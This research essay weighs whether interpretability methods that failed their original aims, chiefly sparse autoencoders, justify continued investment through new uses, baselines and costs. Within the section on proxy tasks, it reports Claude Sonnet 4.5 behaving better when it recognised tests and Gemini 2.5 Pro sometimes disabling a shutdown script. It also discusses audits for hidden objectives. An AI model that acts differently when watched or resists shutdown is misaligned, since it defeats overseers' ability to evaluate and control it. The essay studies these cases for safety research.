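*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps with 1,150 people and found clear benefits in two of three tasks. Participants studied a model's answers on a few images, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers on new images without maps. This tests whether they had learned how the model behaves, not just whether they liked the explanation.

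In one task, a model told huskies from wolves partly by whether there was snow in the background. After three rounds of training, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no maps. Maps that didn't depend on the model gave no benefit, so the improvement wasn't just due to having an extra image to look at. Maps also helped people learn how a model distinguished two families of leaves, but they didn't help with a model that often confused kit foxes and red foxes.

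Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what matters there. A highlighted ear could matter for its shape, size or colour. The maps helped more when the highlighted regions of the two classes were less alike. A patch of snow is easy to understand once a map highlights it, and the snow was visible in the images people studied. This may explain why the maps worked better here than in the tests where the hospital tag was absent.

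The maps have also helped with flaws that nobody planted. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a study that used interpretability methods to show that some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. *Attention IoU* (2025) uses related maps to measure bias in classifiers of celebrity photographs. It found that a model linked blond hair to gender in a way that the dataset's labels didn't account for, although the researchers had chosen to examine gender.

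An unusual map still needs interpretation. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that odd-looking behaviour in a medical model may be valid but rarely needed, so experts often have to check it by hand. User ratings of a map aren't enough either. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave sufficient information and made them trust the model's classification, but a convincing map of a flawed model could score well on both.

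### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Advocates of saliency maps hoped to use them to find problems nobody had thought to look for, much as Peng and colleagues hope to find unknown concepts with sparse autoencoders. In tests with planted flaws, the maps worked fairly well for confirming a visible problem someone already suspected, but were much less reliable for revealing one nobody suspected.

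Sparse autoencoders may not fail in the same way. A saliency map covers one image at a time, and the viewer has to work out what the bright area means, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latents come with descriptions that researchers can check. People also read a heat map differently from a sentence, so the results of these user studies may not apply to sparse autoencoders.

The design of the tests is easier to reuse. The most informative tests kept the flaw secret from users, included models without the flaw to check for false alarms, and had either a control group without the tool or a baseline that didn't use the model. *AuditBench* lacks only the models without the flaw, so it can't measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm.

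## Shared tools and money already spent on sparse autoencoders

A saliency map takes little more than one gradient calculation, so nobody has invested much money in the method. A sparse autoencoder needs expensive training before anyone can use it, but once one organisation has paid for the training and released the result, everyone else can use it almost for free. This gives researchers a reason, good or bad, to look for new uses even if the method failed at its original task.

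### What the first Gemma Scope cost

The main tests that went against sparse autoencoders in 2025 relied heavily on Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind built (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). The main release has more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. Including versions with different levels of sparsity, there are over 2,000 autoencoders. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

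Much of this expense came from covering every layer. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. The team trained dictionaries of this size on 8 billion tokens, which would take about a day at that speed. But training also requires running the language model on all those tokens first, and storing the activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes. A university group might be able to train one dictionary, but probably not hundreds.

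Lieberum and colleagues said they released the suite because they thought the cost of training sparse autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. Training cost wasn't a problem for probes or steering vectors. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped other researchers would apply the method to modern models and find practical uses, such as tackling hallucinations and jailbreaks.

### A second suite after the change of priorities

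In a March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues reported the harmful-intent result and deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Seven of the post's eight authors had helped to build Gemma Scope. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released a much larger suite. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the suite as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, to the company's knowledge.

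| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Summer 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models with every layer covered | 2 | 10 |
| Largest model with every layer covered | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
| Data stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The new suite also includes crosscoders that span several layers of one model, and many transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation in part of a layer.

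The company's announcement for the general public mentioned neither the negative results nor the change of priorities. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, written for other researchers, mentioned the change and said the team still hoped the tools would be useful to the community. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) cite a surge of work using sparse autoencoders and the quality of the research that the first suite made possible. They were still interested in tracing how latents combine to produce an answer and in debugging strange behaviour, but were less excited about designing new kinds of sparse autoencoder. All six had also signed the March 2025 post.

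A company can consistently stop trying to improve a tool while continuing to supply it. But the 2024 spending can't justify the second suite, because the money for that one hadn't been spent yet. Only the expected value of future research can justify it. The surge of outside work is weaker evidence of that value than it seems, because heavy use of a free tool shows that it's worth people's time, but not that it's worth what it cost to train.

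Earlier work made the second suite less expensive. McDougall and colleagues adapted the existing training code and kept most of the original procedure. Within the project, they also shortened training by starting the chat-model dictionaries as copies of the base-model ones and the crosscoders from single-layer dictionaries. Past spending can legitimately affect a decision when it changes the cost of the next step.

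### Neuronpedia and SAELens

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary isn't much use until people can browse it, and many researchers do this on the website Neuronpedia. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for neurons in GPT-2. An early video game on the site had players write explanations of neurons. It collected over 10,000, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin nevertheless dropped the game in early 2024 and devoted the site to supporting researchers, especially those using sparse autoencoders. By March 2025 it held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million latents and similar units and over 50 million explanations.

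Neuronpedia took much less money than training the dictionaries. Its first grant was $2,500, and in February 2024 Lin was paying for the site personally. *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a funding request from that time, asked for $250,000 for a year. Less than a quarter of this was for servers and databases, and most of the rest was for taxes, contractors and Lin's living costs. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, then funded Neuronpedia for a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for Decode Research, the organisation that runs the site. That was 0.7% of the $19 million recommended in the round.

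SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, also started with a small grant. Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to make grants, reports that $25,000 supported six months of research by Joseph Bloom in 2023. Bloom used the money to release the library and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund uses this example to attract donors, so it chose a grant that went well. Still, Bloom's career shows that expertise in one tool can lead to a much broader job.

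### Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama

In January 2025, Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The same autoencoders powered Ember, a service that lets customers inspect and control models. Goodfire presented the release as part of its commitment to research collaboration. It named Rakuten and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research among Ember's users. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's change of priorities, Goodfire announced that it had raised $50 million.

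Other researchers reused the dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues used it to compare datasets, find concepts that occur together, cluster documents and search for texts with a given property. They also reused 61,521 of the existing descriptions. Kempf and colleagues then used the same dictionary to test the method against a better language-model baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a Goodfire dictionary when they replicated the auditing game.

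Researchers who borrow a tool are limited by its owner's choices. Goodfire's interface accepted only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Jiang and colleagues restricted their analysis to shorter texts. Goodfire had also removed some latents because they represented harmful content, such as graphic descriptions of crimes. Together with latents that never fired, these made up about 3.5% of the dictionary for the larger model and 30% for the smaller one. Removing harmful latents is understandable for a company giving away a tool that can steer models, but a researcher looking for dangerous behaviour could miss it because the relevant latents are gone.

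Researchers also have an incentive to study models that already have dictionaries. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added the Goodfire dictionary for the larger Llama model "by popular demand" and noted that it was in time for researchers' replies to reviewers at a major machine-learning conference.

Free dictionaries may have encouraged researchers to analyse text rather than study a model's internals, whether or not text analysis is the more important use for alignment. Jiang and colleagues used Llama only to read other models' answers, so one dictionary was enough to compare Grok-4, Gemini and many others. Studying what Grok-4 represents internally requires access to its activations and usually a new dictionary.

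### When an existing dictionary is worth using

Whether a sparse autoencoder saves money depends partly on whether its user has to pay for the training. Suppose, with invented figures, that training one costs 100 units, and that an analysis costs 0.5 units with the autoencoder and 1 unit with a language-model baseline. If the results are equally good, anyone who already has the autoencoder saves 0.5 units per analysis. Anyone who has to train it first needs 200 analyses to break even.

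The results may also differ in quality. Let v be the extra value of the autoencoder's results per analysis, in the same units, which is negative if they are worse than the baseline's. Using an existing autoencoder is worthwhile if 0.5 + v is above zero. Training one for n analyses is worthwhile only if

$$n(0.5 + v) > 100$$

| Quality of the autoencoder's results | v | Use an existing one? | Analyses needed to recover training costs |
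|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat better | 0.3 | Yes | 125 |
| Equal | 0 | Yes | 200 |
| Somewhat worse | −0.3 | Yes | 500 |
| Much worse | −0.6 | No | Never |

If a developer replaces a model after 50 analyses, training a new autoencoder for that model isn't worthwhile in any of these cases. A small advantage can therefore be enough to justify using an existing dictionary but not enough to justify training a new one for every model. Even somewhat worse results can be worth having if someone else has paid for the training, so widespread reuse doesn't show that sparse autoencoders beat their baselines.

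If 20 groups each run 10 analyses of equal quality on a shared autoencoder, together they recover its full cost, which none would have recovered alone. This is a good argument for public suites of autoencoders, provided the groups wouldn't have done something more valuable with their time.

The full costs are harder to compare because Jiang and colleagues' token counts cover only running costs, including relabelling some latents. A user also has to run a 70-billion-parameter reader model and learn to interpret the results. Smith and colleagues suggested that researchers who want a practical tool, rather than the model's true concepts, might reasonably accept a lower-quality dictionary that costs less to train. In the example, cutting the training cost from 100 units to 20 would reduce the number of analyses needed to break even from 200 to 40.

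### Three explanations for continued use

Google DeepMind can't recover the compute it used on Gemma Scope, so treating that spending in itself as a reason to use sparse autoencoders would be the sunk-cost fallacy. People may do this to avoid admitting that the money was wasted, which psychologists study as escalation of commitment. One way to look for it is to compare people who chose a failing project with people who inherited it. Both groups face the same future costs and benefits, so if those who chose it are more reluctant to stop, that would suggest past spending is influencing them.

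Researchers may also keep using sparse autoencoders because an existing dictionary costs little to use. That isn't a mistake, but the low cost of reuse gives them little reason to train a dictionary for a new model.

The third explanation is that people's skills, jobs and income depend on the method. A researcher who knows how to train sparse autoencoders might need months to become equally good at something else, and a company can't instantly replace the technology behind its product. Courses also teach these skills to people who never spent money on training a sparse autoencoder. For example, ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, planned to update its material to use Gemma Scope 2. It may be rational for each of these people to continue working on the method even if the field would benefit from fewer of them doing so.

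| Explanation | What happens when a new model has no dictionary | Who is most reluctant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost fallacy | The original funders pay for another, even if a baseline offers better value | People responsible for the earlier spending |
| Low cost of reuse | Most researchers use a baseline | Nobody, once another method offers better value |
| Skills, careers and products | People who depend on the method train another | People whose work depends on it, including newcomers |

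Sunk costs alone don't explain the existing evidence. The team that built Gemma Scope published one of the most influential results against sparse autoencoders within a year of releasing it, although they had more reason than most to defend the method. Lin also abandoned a finished game to build something more useful.

Neuronpedia has since expanded beyond sparse autoencoders. On its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it announced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, a viewer for over 36,000 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in June, and a tool called the Jacobian lens in July. It was still adding sparse autoencoders in June. Its servers, interface and staff can evidently support other methods, so its survival doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia also stated in its January 2025 terms of use that it had no plans to make money, so commercial pressure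 is an unlikely explanation for its continued support of them.

Jiang, Kempf and their colleagues chose the Goodfire dictionary because reusing it cost little. That reason doesn't apply to Google DeepMind, which trained new dictionaries for ten models, or to Anthropic, which trained a new sparse autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview. Both companies may have reasonably expected useful results, but they may also have chosen the method out of habit because their teams know it well. The two reasons are hard to separate because a team's expertise also makes a new dictionary less expensive to train.

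Goodfire has the clearest financial interest, since it built Ember on sparse autoencoders. But the company has also formed partnerships in genomics and materials science, and investors may be funding its general ability to interpret models rather than one method.

Better evidence would come from decisions in which the explanations predict different choices. For example, a funder could send reviewers two versions of a proposal for a new dictionary that differ only in whether they mention the team's earlier spending. If reviewers favoured the version that mentioned it, sunk costs would be a likely cause. Both versions would have to describe the team's existing skills and code, because these are legitimate reasons to expect lower costs. A laboratory could also record, before testing a method, which result would make it stop. If it continued anyway, its reasons would be easier to examine than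 if it had set no limit.

One could test how much skills and products influence the choice of sparse autoencoders by following researchers who change jobs. If they still choose the method when their new employer has no product or dictionary to support, commercial pressure isn't the reason. Familiarity might be, so the comparison would need people with similar training who had learned other methods too.

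### Whether the field invested too much

Smith and colleagues thought the best justification for the research community's large investment in sparse autoencoders had been the hope that the method would transform the rest of interpretability. When that came to seem less likely, they speculated that the field was over-invested, though they didn't claim that the original investment had been foolish. They judged further work by what they expected it to achieve, which is the opposite of sunk-cost reasoning. They also thought future work could be valuable if it focused on understanding the method's limits, partly because it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

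One reply is that shared dictionaries let researchers discover these limits at relatively low cost. *AxBench* and the probing tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, used existing dictionaries. If each group had needed to train its own, some of these tests would probably never have happened, and the critics would have faced the objection that they had trained their dictionaries badly. A negative result can be very valuable if it stops dozens of researchers from pursuing an approach that doesn't work.

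McDougall and colleagues invite more tests of this kind. Their open problems for users of Gemma Scope 2 include finding practical tasks on which sparse autoencoders can compete with simple baselines, and seeing how well they do. Other problems are to find out how much the dictionaries miss and whether they can help in auditing games. The new suite lets critics check whether earlier failures were due to old dictionaries or small models.

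This reply justifies the first suite better than it justifies the size of the second. Researchers could run many useful tests with dictionaries for a few layers of one or two models. Covering every layer mainly helps researchers trace computations through a whole model, so whether the extra cost is justified depends on how valuable that tracing turns out to be.

The two positions are compatible, since the first suite may have been a good investment even if too many people later worked on improving sparse autoencoders. The figures for compute, storage and grants don't show how many people would have been right, because the largest investment may have been researchers' time. Philanthropic grants for the shared infrastructure were certainly small, so if the field over-invested, the excess was probably in laboratories' compute and skilled staff's time.

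Since March 2025, laboratories have kept funding both sparse autoencoders and alternatives to them. Google DeepMind paid for the second Gemma Scope suite while turning to other subjects, such as models that reason at length. Researchers are drawing on the suite; *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, introduces it as background for a study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Anthropic trained new sparse autoencoders for its audits while developing natural language autoencoders.

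Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown far beyond the early grants for these tools. According to Manifund, the research organisation Timaeus received $143,000 in 2023 and later merged with Resolution, which secured a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Manifund doesn't connect that grant with sparse autoencoders. With this much money available, the main loss from continuing with a weak method may be the other research the same people could have done.

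## What the cases share and how to tell value from reputation-saving

Whether people should keep working on a refuted method depends on how good it is at its new task, which varies a lot across the eight cases. In the table, "before" means before the method's main negative results, and "strongest baseline" means the best alternative researchers have tested at the new task.

| Case | Headline aim | New use | Form | Proposed before? | Proposed by | Strongest baseline | Result |
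|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), general argument | Complete, clean list of a model's concepts, for monitoring and control | Discovering unknown concepts | Whole method moves | Yes, as one of several hopes | Early proponents, then Peng and colleagues | Linear probes, used to find faults in datasets | Probes found the same faults, less easily |
| SAEs on text data | Same | Generating hypotheses | Whole method moves | At about the same time | Movva and colleagues | Language-model agents that run tests | Beat simpler methods, lost to agents |
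| SAEs and crosscoders for comparing models | Same | Finding differences between models | Whole method moves | Crosscoders yes, reading answers no | Anthropic; Jiang and colleagues | A language model reading answers; simple activation differences | No clear advantage over either |
| SAEs in audits | Same | Finding hidden objectives | Whole method moves | At about the same time | Anthropic | Varied prompting; searching training data | Little or no gain in controlled tests |
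| Contrast pairs from contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Finding what a model knows without labels | Finding and steering with directions | One component survives | Yes | Zou and colleagues, among others | Prompting | Slightly better at detection, much worse at steering |
| CCS as a baseline | Same | Reference score for newer probes | Stays as a baseline | No | Mostly developers of newer methods | Perplexity | Lost on all four models tested |
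| Influence functions | Predicting retraining without an example | Estimating a small adjustment to the trained model | Quantity reinterpreted | No | Bae and colleagues | Keyword search | Better on some properties of text, worse on others |
| Saliency maps | Showing which parts of an input mattered | Debugging | Whole method, narrower task | Yes | Early proponents | Edge detectors; users without maps | Helped with visible flaws, unreliable for unsuspected ones |

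In most of the cases, the new use appeared before the main criticism of the method or at about the same time, which doesn't fit a simple story of proponents inventing a purpose for a method after it fails. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used latents in 2023 to pinpoint what caused a particular behaviour. Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, before the main negative results on sparse autoencoders. HypotheSAEs and the auditing game appeared in early 2025, as those results were coming out. Zou and colleagues published representation engineering about two months before Farquhar and colleagues' critique of CCS. Three uses clearly came afterwards: the reinterpretation of influence functions, CCS as a baseline, and the use of a sparse autoencoder to compare two models' answers.

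The case for sparse autoencoders changed mostly in emphasis. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, still thought that using them to find things nobody had anticipated was promising, but called this a weaker claim on its own than the original hopes. A purpose proposed early is more credible than one invented after a failure, because nobody chose it to fit the results. However, a method promoted for many uses has many chances to succeed at one of them.

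Defending a reputation is also a poor explanation for several of the cases. Zou and colleagues didn't introduce CCS, and Bae and colleagues didn't introduce influence functions to machine learning. Peng and colleagues have more at stake, because one of their two main examples is their own method.

### Why the new task needs its own baseline

The usual argument for baselines is that a tool is worth only its improvement over the next-best option. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the auditing game, argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025) that beating a baseline is also evidence that an insight is real and matters.

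Marks worries that some insights are illusory, such as those from saliency maps that look just as convincing for a network with random weights. Other insights could be true but unimportant. For example, Marks imagines finding that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long, without noticeably affecting the model's behaviour. Checks such as randomising the weights can catch some illusions, but researchers usually invent these checks after somebody has been fooled. A practical task can expose both problems, since an illusory or trivial insight is unlikely to help anyone do the task better.

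Other methods have to be able to attempt the task too. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, and the baselines would include telling the model to be honest, showing it examples and fine-tuning it on the same data. Only interpretability methods can attempt "Find the circuit for this behaviour", so that task doesn't qualify.

Marks compares interpretability with neuroscience, which some people hoped would produce a truth serum. As far as Marks knows, no drug based on neuroscience works better as one than alcohol. The discoveries of neuroscience may be real, but someone who wants a truth serum would also want to know how far they are from producing a drug that works better than alcohol.

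This kind of test is especially important for a refuted method, because the same theory often motivated both its old use and its new one. People expected latents to work as detectors because they thought latents would match the model's own concepts, which was also a reason to expect good discoveries. When detection fails, the theory becomes less credible, so discovery needs more direct evidence than before.

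The requirement applies more to claims about methods than to discoveries made with them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction. It describes a project in which researchers studying hallucinations with sparse autoencoders found, by chance, latents that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers or say that it didn't know. That finding stands even if a simpler method could have produced it, but the simpler method matters a great deal if someone cites the finding as a reason to use sparse autoencoders.

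### What a good baseline should change people's minds about

In March 2025, after Smith and colleagues published their negative results, Marks argued in a discussion with Nanda on X that people can draw two conclusions when a simple method matches a sparse autoencoder. One is that the task was easier than it looked, so the autoencoder's success is less impressive. The other is that fewer tasks need interpretability than people thought, which lowers the value of the whole field.

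Which conclusion is stronger depends on the baseline. In the auditing game, searching the training data worked well without looking inside the model, and Marks took this almost entirely as evidence against the need for interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues found dataset faults with linear probes by examining what the probes responded to, which is arguably interpretability too. Their result therefore mostly transferred credit from one interpretability method to another.

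Marks's remaining example was SHIFT, a method from Marks's own work. The task was to classify biographies as belonging to professors or nurses when every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female. SHIFT found latents related to gender and removed their influence, so that the classifier learned about professions instead. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training later proved to work about as well. Marks conceded that the task had been easier than expected and that this lowered confidence in SHIFT. Marks still thought SHIFT could work on tasks where deleting words wouldn't, but said it would remain under suspicion of being "fancy token deletion" until somebody demonstrated such a task.

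Nanda and Marks disagreed about what the harmful-intent experiment tested. Marks thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few meaningful concepts, which isn't specific to sparse autoencoders. Nanda replied that a method justified on practical grounds should help with tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one. Nanda would have been happy if the autoencoders had come close to the probes, but thought the large gap implied the autoencoders hadn't found the right concepts.

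Another participant suggested treating sparse autoencoders as one unsupervised technique among others, like clustering algorithms. Such techniques are good for a first look at a model or dataset, but they often divide things up in inconvenient ways and leave odd gaps. Once someone has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably give better results. This view fits most of the later evidence quite well. On this view, the obvious competitors to sparse autoencoders are other ways of getting a first look, such as clustering and asking a language model to read the data.

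Marks was happy with this description and had never expected much more. Many people had hoped that sparse autoencoders would lead to a complete and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and Marks thought they needed to revise their expectations substantially. Marks doubted that such an account would be much more valuable than a vague one. On this view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, approximate interpretability should already be useful for something.

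This principle is helpful because it gives critics something to test now. But it isn't obviously right, because some tools are nearly worthless until they pass a threshold. If a monitor has to show that a model has no hidden objectives, a partial list of the model's concepts may give no reassurance, since the dangerous concept could be missing. The principle is more convincing for generating hypotheses, where a partial list can still contain something useful.

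They also disagreed about how much discovery is worth. Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest comes from controlling how a model reaches its answers when no available data can separate good reasoning from bad, as in the biographies task. A participant doubted that this situation would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. If Marks is roughly right, a method that works only for discovery could be useful but would miss most of interpretability's expected value.

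### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had turned the demand for practical tests into a general approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models to track progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

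The team applied this standard to its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how well they reconstructed activations with few latents. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little from this about whether the method would be useful, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable. It learned far more from testing the method on practical tasks. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

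Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this recognition in the model's activations and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's team said that in 2024 it would have expected sparse autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the same example to argue for testing research on concrete tasks.

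In this example, contrast pairs also succeeded at something people wanted to do. The 8% figure needs some care, because the direction could itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour. The team thought this was unlikely but important to check.

Sometimes researchers don't need access to activations. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

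In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues similarly argue that the main thing interpretability lacks is a way to evaluate methods. They propose judging insights by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

Proxy tasks can also mislead, because researchers who optimise for one may learn its quirks instead of solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now". Google DeepMind's team raised a related concern about the auditing game, where the auditors had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, and the team was very unsure that this would work on a real hidden goal.

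### Replies to the demand for baselines

One reply is that a new task may not have a good measure of success yet. This is a real problem for discovery, because researchers can check a proposed concept but can't easily say how interesting it is or what the method missed. Leo Gao, who led an influential paper on scaling sparse autoencoders, defends research with imperfect measures in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wants to understand neural networks fully, and says every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

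That is a good reason to continue research, but not to claim that a method already works. An imperfect measure can still be fair if it is applied to every method. The auditing studies tested tools on the same models, with known answers, and Xu and colleagues built text datasets in which they knew which differences a method should find. If nobody can measure success at a new task, nobody yet knows whether the refuted method is good at it.

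Another reply is that today's baselines, such as prompting and reading a model's reasoning, could fail on a model that hides its thoughts well. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, a follow-up post, Marks tries to predict where ordinary methods will fail. The post's slogan for ordinary machine learning is "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Interpretability should therefore have its best chance on problems that can't be observed in a model's behaviour.

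Suppose all the chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from another. A classifier can get every training example right by recognising the hospital, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients. More speculatively, an aligned model and a model that is waiting for a chance to seize power could behave identically in every test anyone can devise and differ only in how they reach their answers.

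These examples suggest experiments, which makes them more useful than a general warning that baselines might fail. Researchers can build a case where ordinary methods should fail and see whether the proposed method succeeds. They still need to run the baselines. To Marks's knowledge, simply asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong competitor in every study of lie detection.

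The last reply is that new methods need time. Kantamneni and Engels say in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that many great scientific advances took years to produce results, and they accept that future sparse autoencoders might be much better. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post goes further, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen what people would do with mechanics and evolution.

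Gao gives some evidence that patience can be worthwhile. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language-model behaviour using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models trained to be easier to understand.

However, the appeal to time can be made equally well for nearly every method, including those that will never succeed. It is a much better argument for a varied portfolio of research than for any particular method in it. Kantamneni and Engels also distinguish it from the claim that current sparse autoencoders are useful, for which they say there is still little evidence. A proponent can make the appeal more informative by saying what should improve and by when. Google DeepMind's team suggests checking exploratory projects after about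 two weeks. A whole research programme would need a much longer deadline, but it could be checked in the same way.

### Why one success among many attempts proves little

Suppose researchers try a refuted method on 20 independent tasks, and that it is exactly as good as the baseline on all of them. On each task, random variation gives the method a 5% chance of a statistically significant win. The chance of at least one win is

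$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So there is a 64% chance that the researchers will have a success to publish. If they report only that task, readers will see a result that seems to have had a 5% chance of arising by luck. The same happens, without any dishonesty, if 20 separate groups try one task each and only those that succeed write papers.

| What counts as success | Chance of success by luck alone |
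|---|---|
| A win on one task named in advance | 5% |
| At least one win in 20 tasks | 64% |
| At least four wins in 20 tasks | 1.6% |
| At least one win in 20 tasks that is repeated on new data | 5% |

Naming the task in advance helps because it leaves only one chance to win. The researchers should also name the baseline and the measure of success, or they can search among those for a win instead. Counting failures helps because readers can compare the number of wins with what luck would produce. Four wins in 20 would be impressive, whereas luck alone would produce one on average.

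Kantamneni and Engels found this kind of selection within a single study. They were excited when sparse autoencoders seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but they had been comparing the best scores on the test data. When they had to choose the method using separate validation data, they couldn't reliably tell where the autoencoder would win, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

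The search for a new use favours tasks with weak baselines as well as lucky results. If the method ties with the best possible baseline on all 20 tasks, but researchers overlook that baseline on five of them and use a worse one, the method will appear to win on about five tasks. Larger datasets won't remove these false wins, and will make them look more certain. To remove them, someone has to try hard to find a better baseline, as Kempf and colleagues did for model comparison.

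This is in some tension with Google DeepMind's advice, which allows researchers to choose a proxy task after making a discovery. Choosing the task afterwards is a reasonable way to check the discovery, since a prediction based on it can still fail, but it is a poor way to compare methods, because people will naturally choose a task that suits the one they used. Marks also starts from existing tools and looks for problems they might solve, and admits this is "a bit of an odd exercise." The follow-up post reduces the risk of choosing a favourable task by explaining beforehand why baselines should fail at those problems. Even so, Smith and colleagues were wrong to expect sparse autoencoders to generalise well on harmful intent, although their reason was plausible.

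Peng and colleagues list ten research problems that might suit sparse autoencoders, including how language models stereotype demographic groups and what information from court hearings judges use in bail decisions. This list makes a fairer test of discovery possible. If researchers compared sparse autoencoders with strong baselines on all ten problems and published every result, the number of wins would be much more informative than another isolated success. If sparse autoencoders had no real advantage, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant win but only about a 1% chance of three or more.

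### Observable signs

Someone who mainly wants to protect a reputation has reasons to play down the original failure, state the new claim vaguely and keep spending as before. Someone who has found a valuable use can be open about the failure and risk another one. If the use is valuable, people with no stake in the method should also want to adopt it. The table applies these signs to each case.

| Case | Is the original failure conceded? | Could the new claim fail? | Do outsiders use it? | Has spending fallen to match? |
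|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, general argument | Mostly, with more hope for known concepts in the later version | Yes, on discovery tasks | Yes, helped by free dictionaries | Mixed |
| SAEs on text data | Yes, by Peng and colleagues | Yes, and agents have beaten it | Yes, including as a rival to beat | Little to cut |
| SAEs and crosscoders for comparing models | Yes, including crosscoders' false positives | Yes, and its early advantage shrank | Yes | Partly, as some researchers moved to simpler methods |
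| SAEs in audits | Yes, by Marks | Yes, and it mostly has | Some | No clear cut |
| Contrast pairs | Yes, since most users dropped the CCS training rule | Yes | Yes, very widely | Little to cut |
| CCS as a baseline | Yes | Hardly, since a reference score doesn't have to win | Yes, mostly developers of rivals | Little to cut |
| Influence functions | Yes | Partly, since the new quantity was designed to fit | Yes, though some still want the old one | No, the work expanded to larger models |
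| Saliency maps | Partly, as critics dispute the tests | Yes, with planted flaws | Yes, for example in medical imaging | Little to cut |

The most useful sign is whether the new claim could fail, because a claim that passes a risky test is credible whoever makes it. Influence functions are the least clear case, because Bae and colleagues defined the new quantity to fit what the formula computes. The riskier claim is that this quantity helps people understand where a model's behaviour came from, and keyword search is a serious alternative for that purpose.

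Concessions are weaker evidence because they are easy to make once everyone has seen the results. Proponents can even protect a method by giving up one task to put another beyond criticism. A concession matters only if it rules something out, and the later version of Peng and colleagues' argument rules out less than the first.

Adoption by outsiders can also mislead. It is good evidence that contrast pairs are valuable, because researchers could easily choose something else and the pairs need no special infrastructure. It is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders, because free dictionaries make them easy to try. The wide use of CCS as a baseline mainly shows that people know about it.

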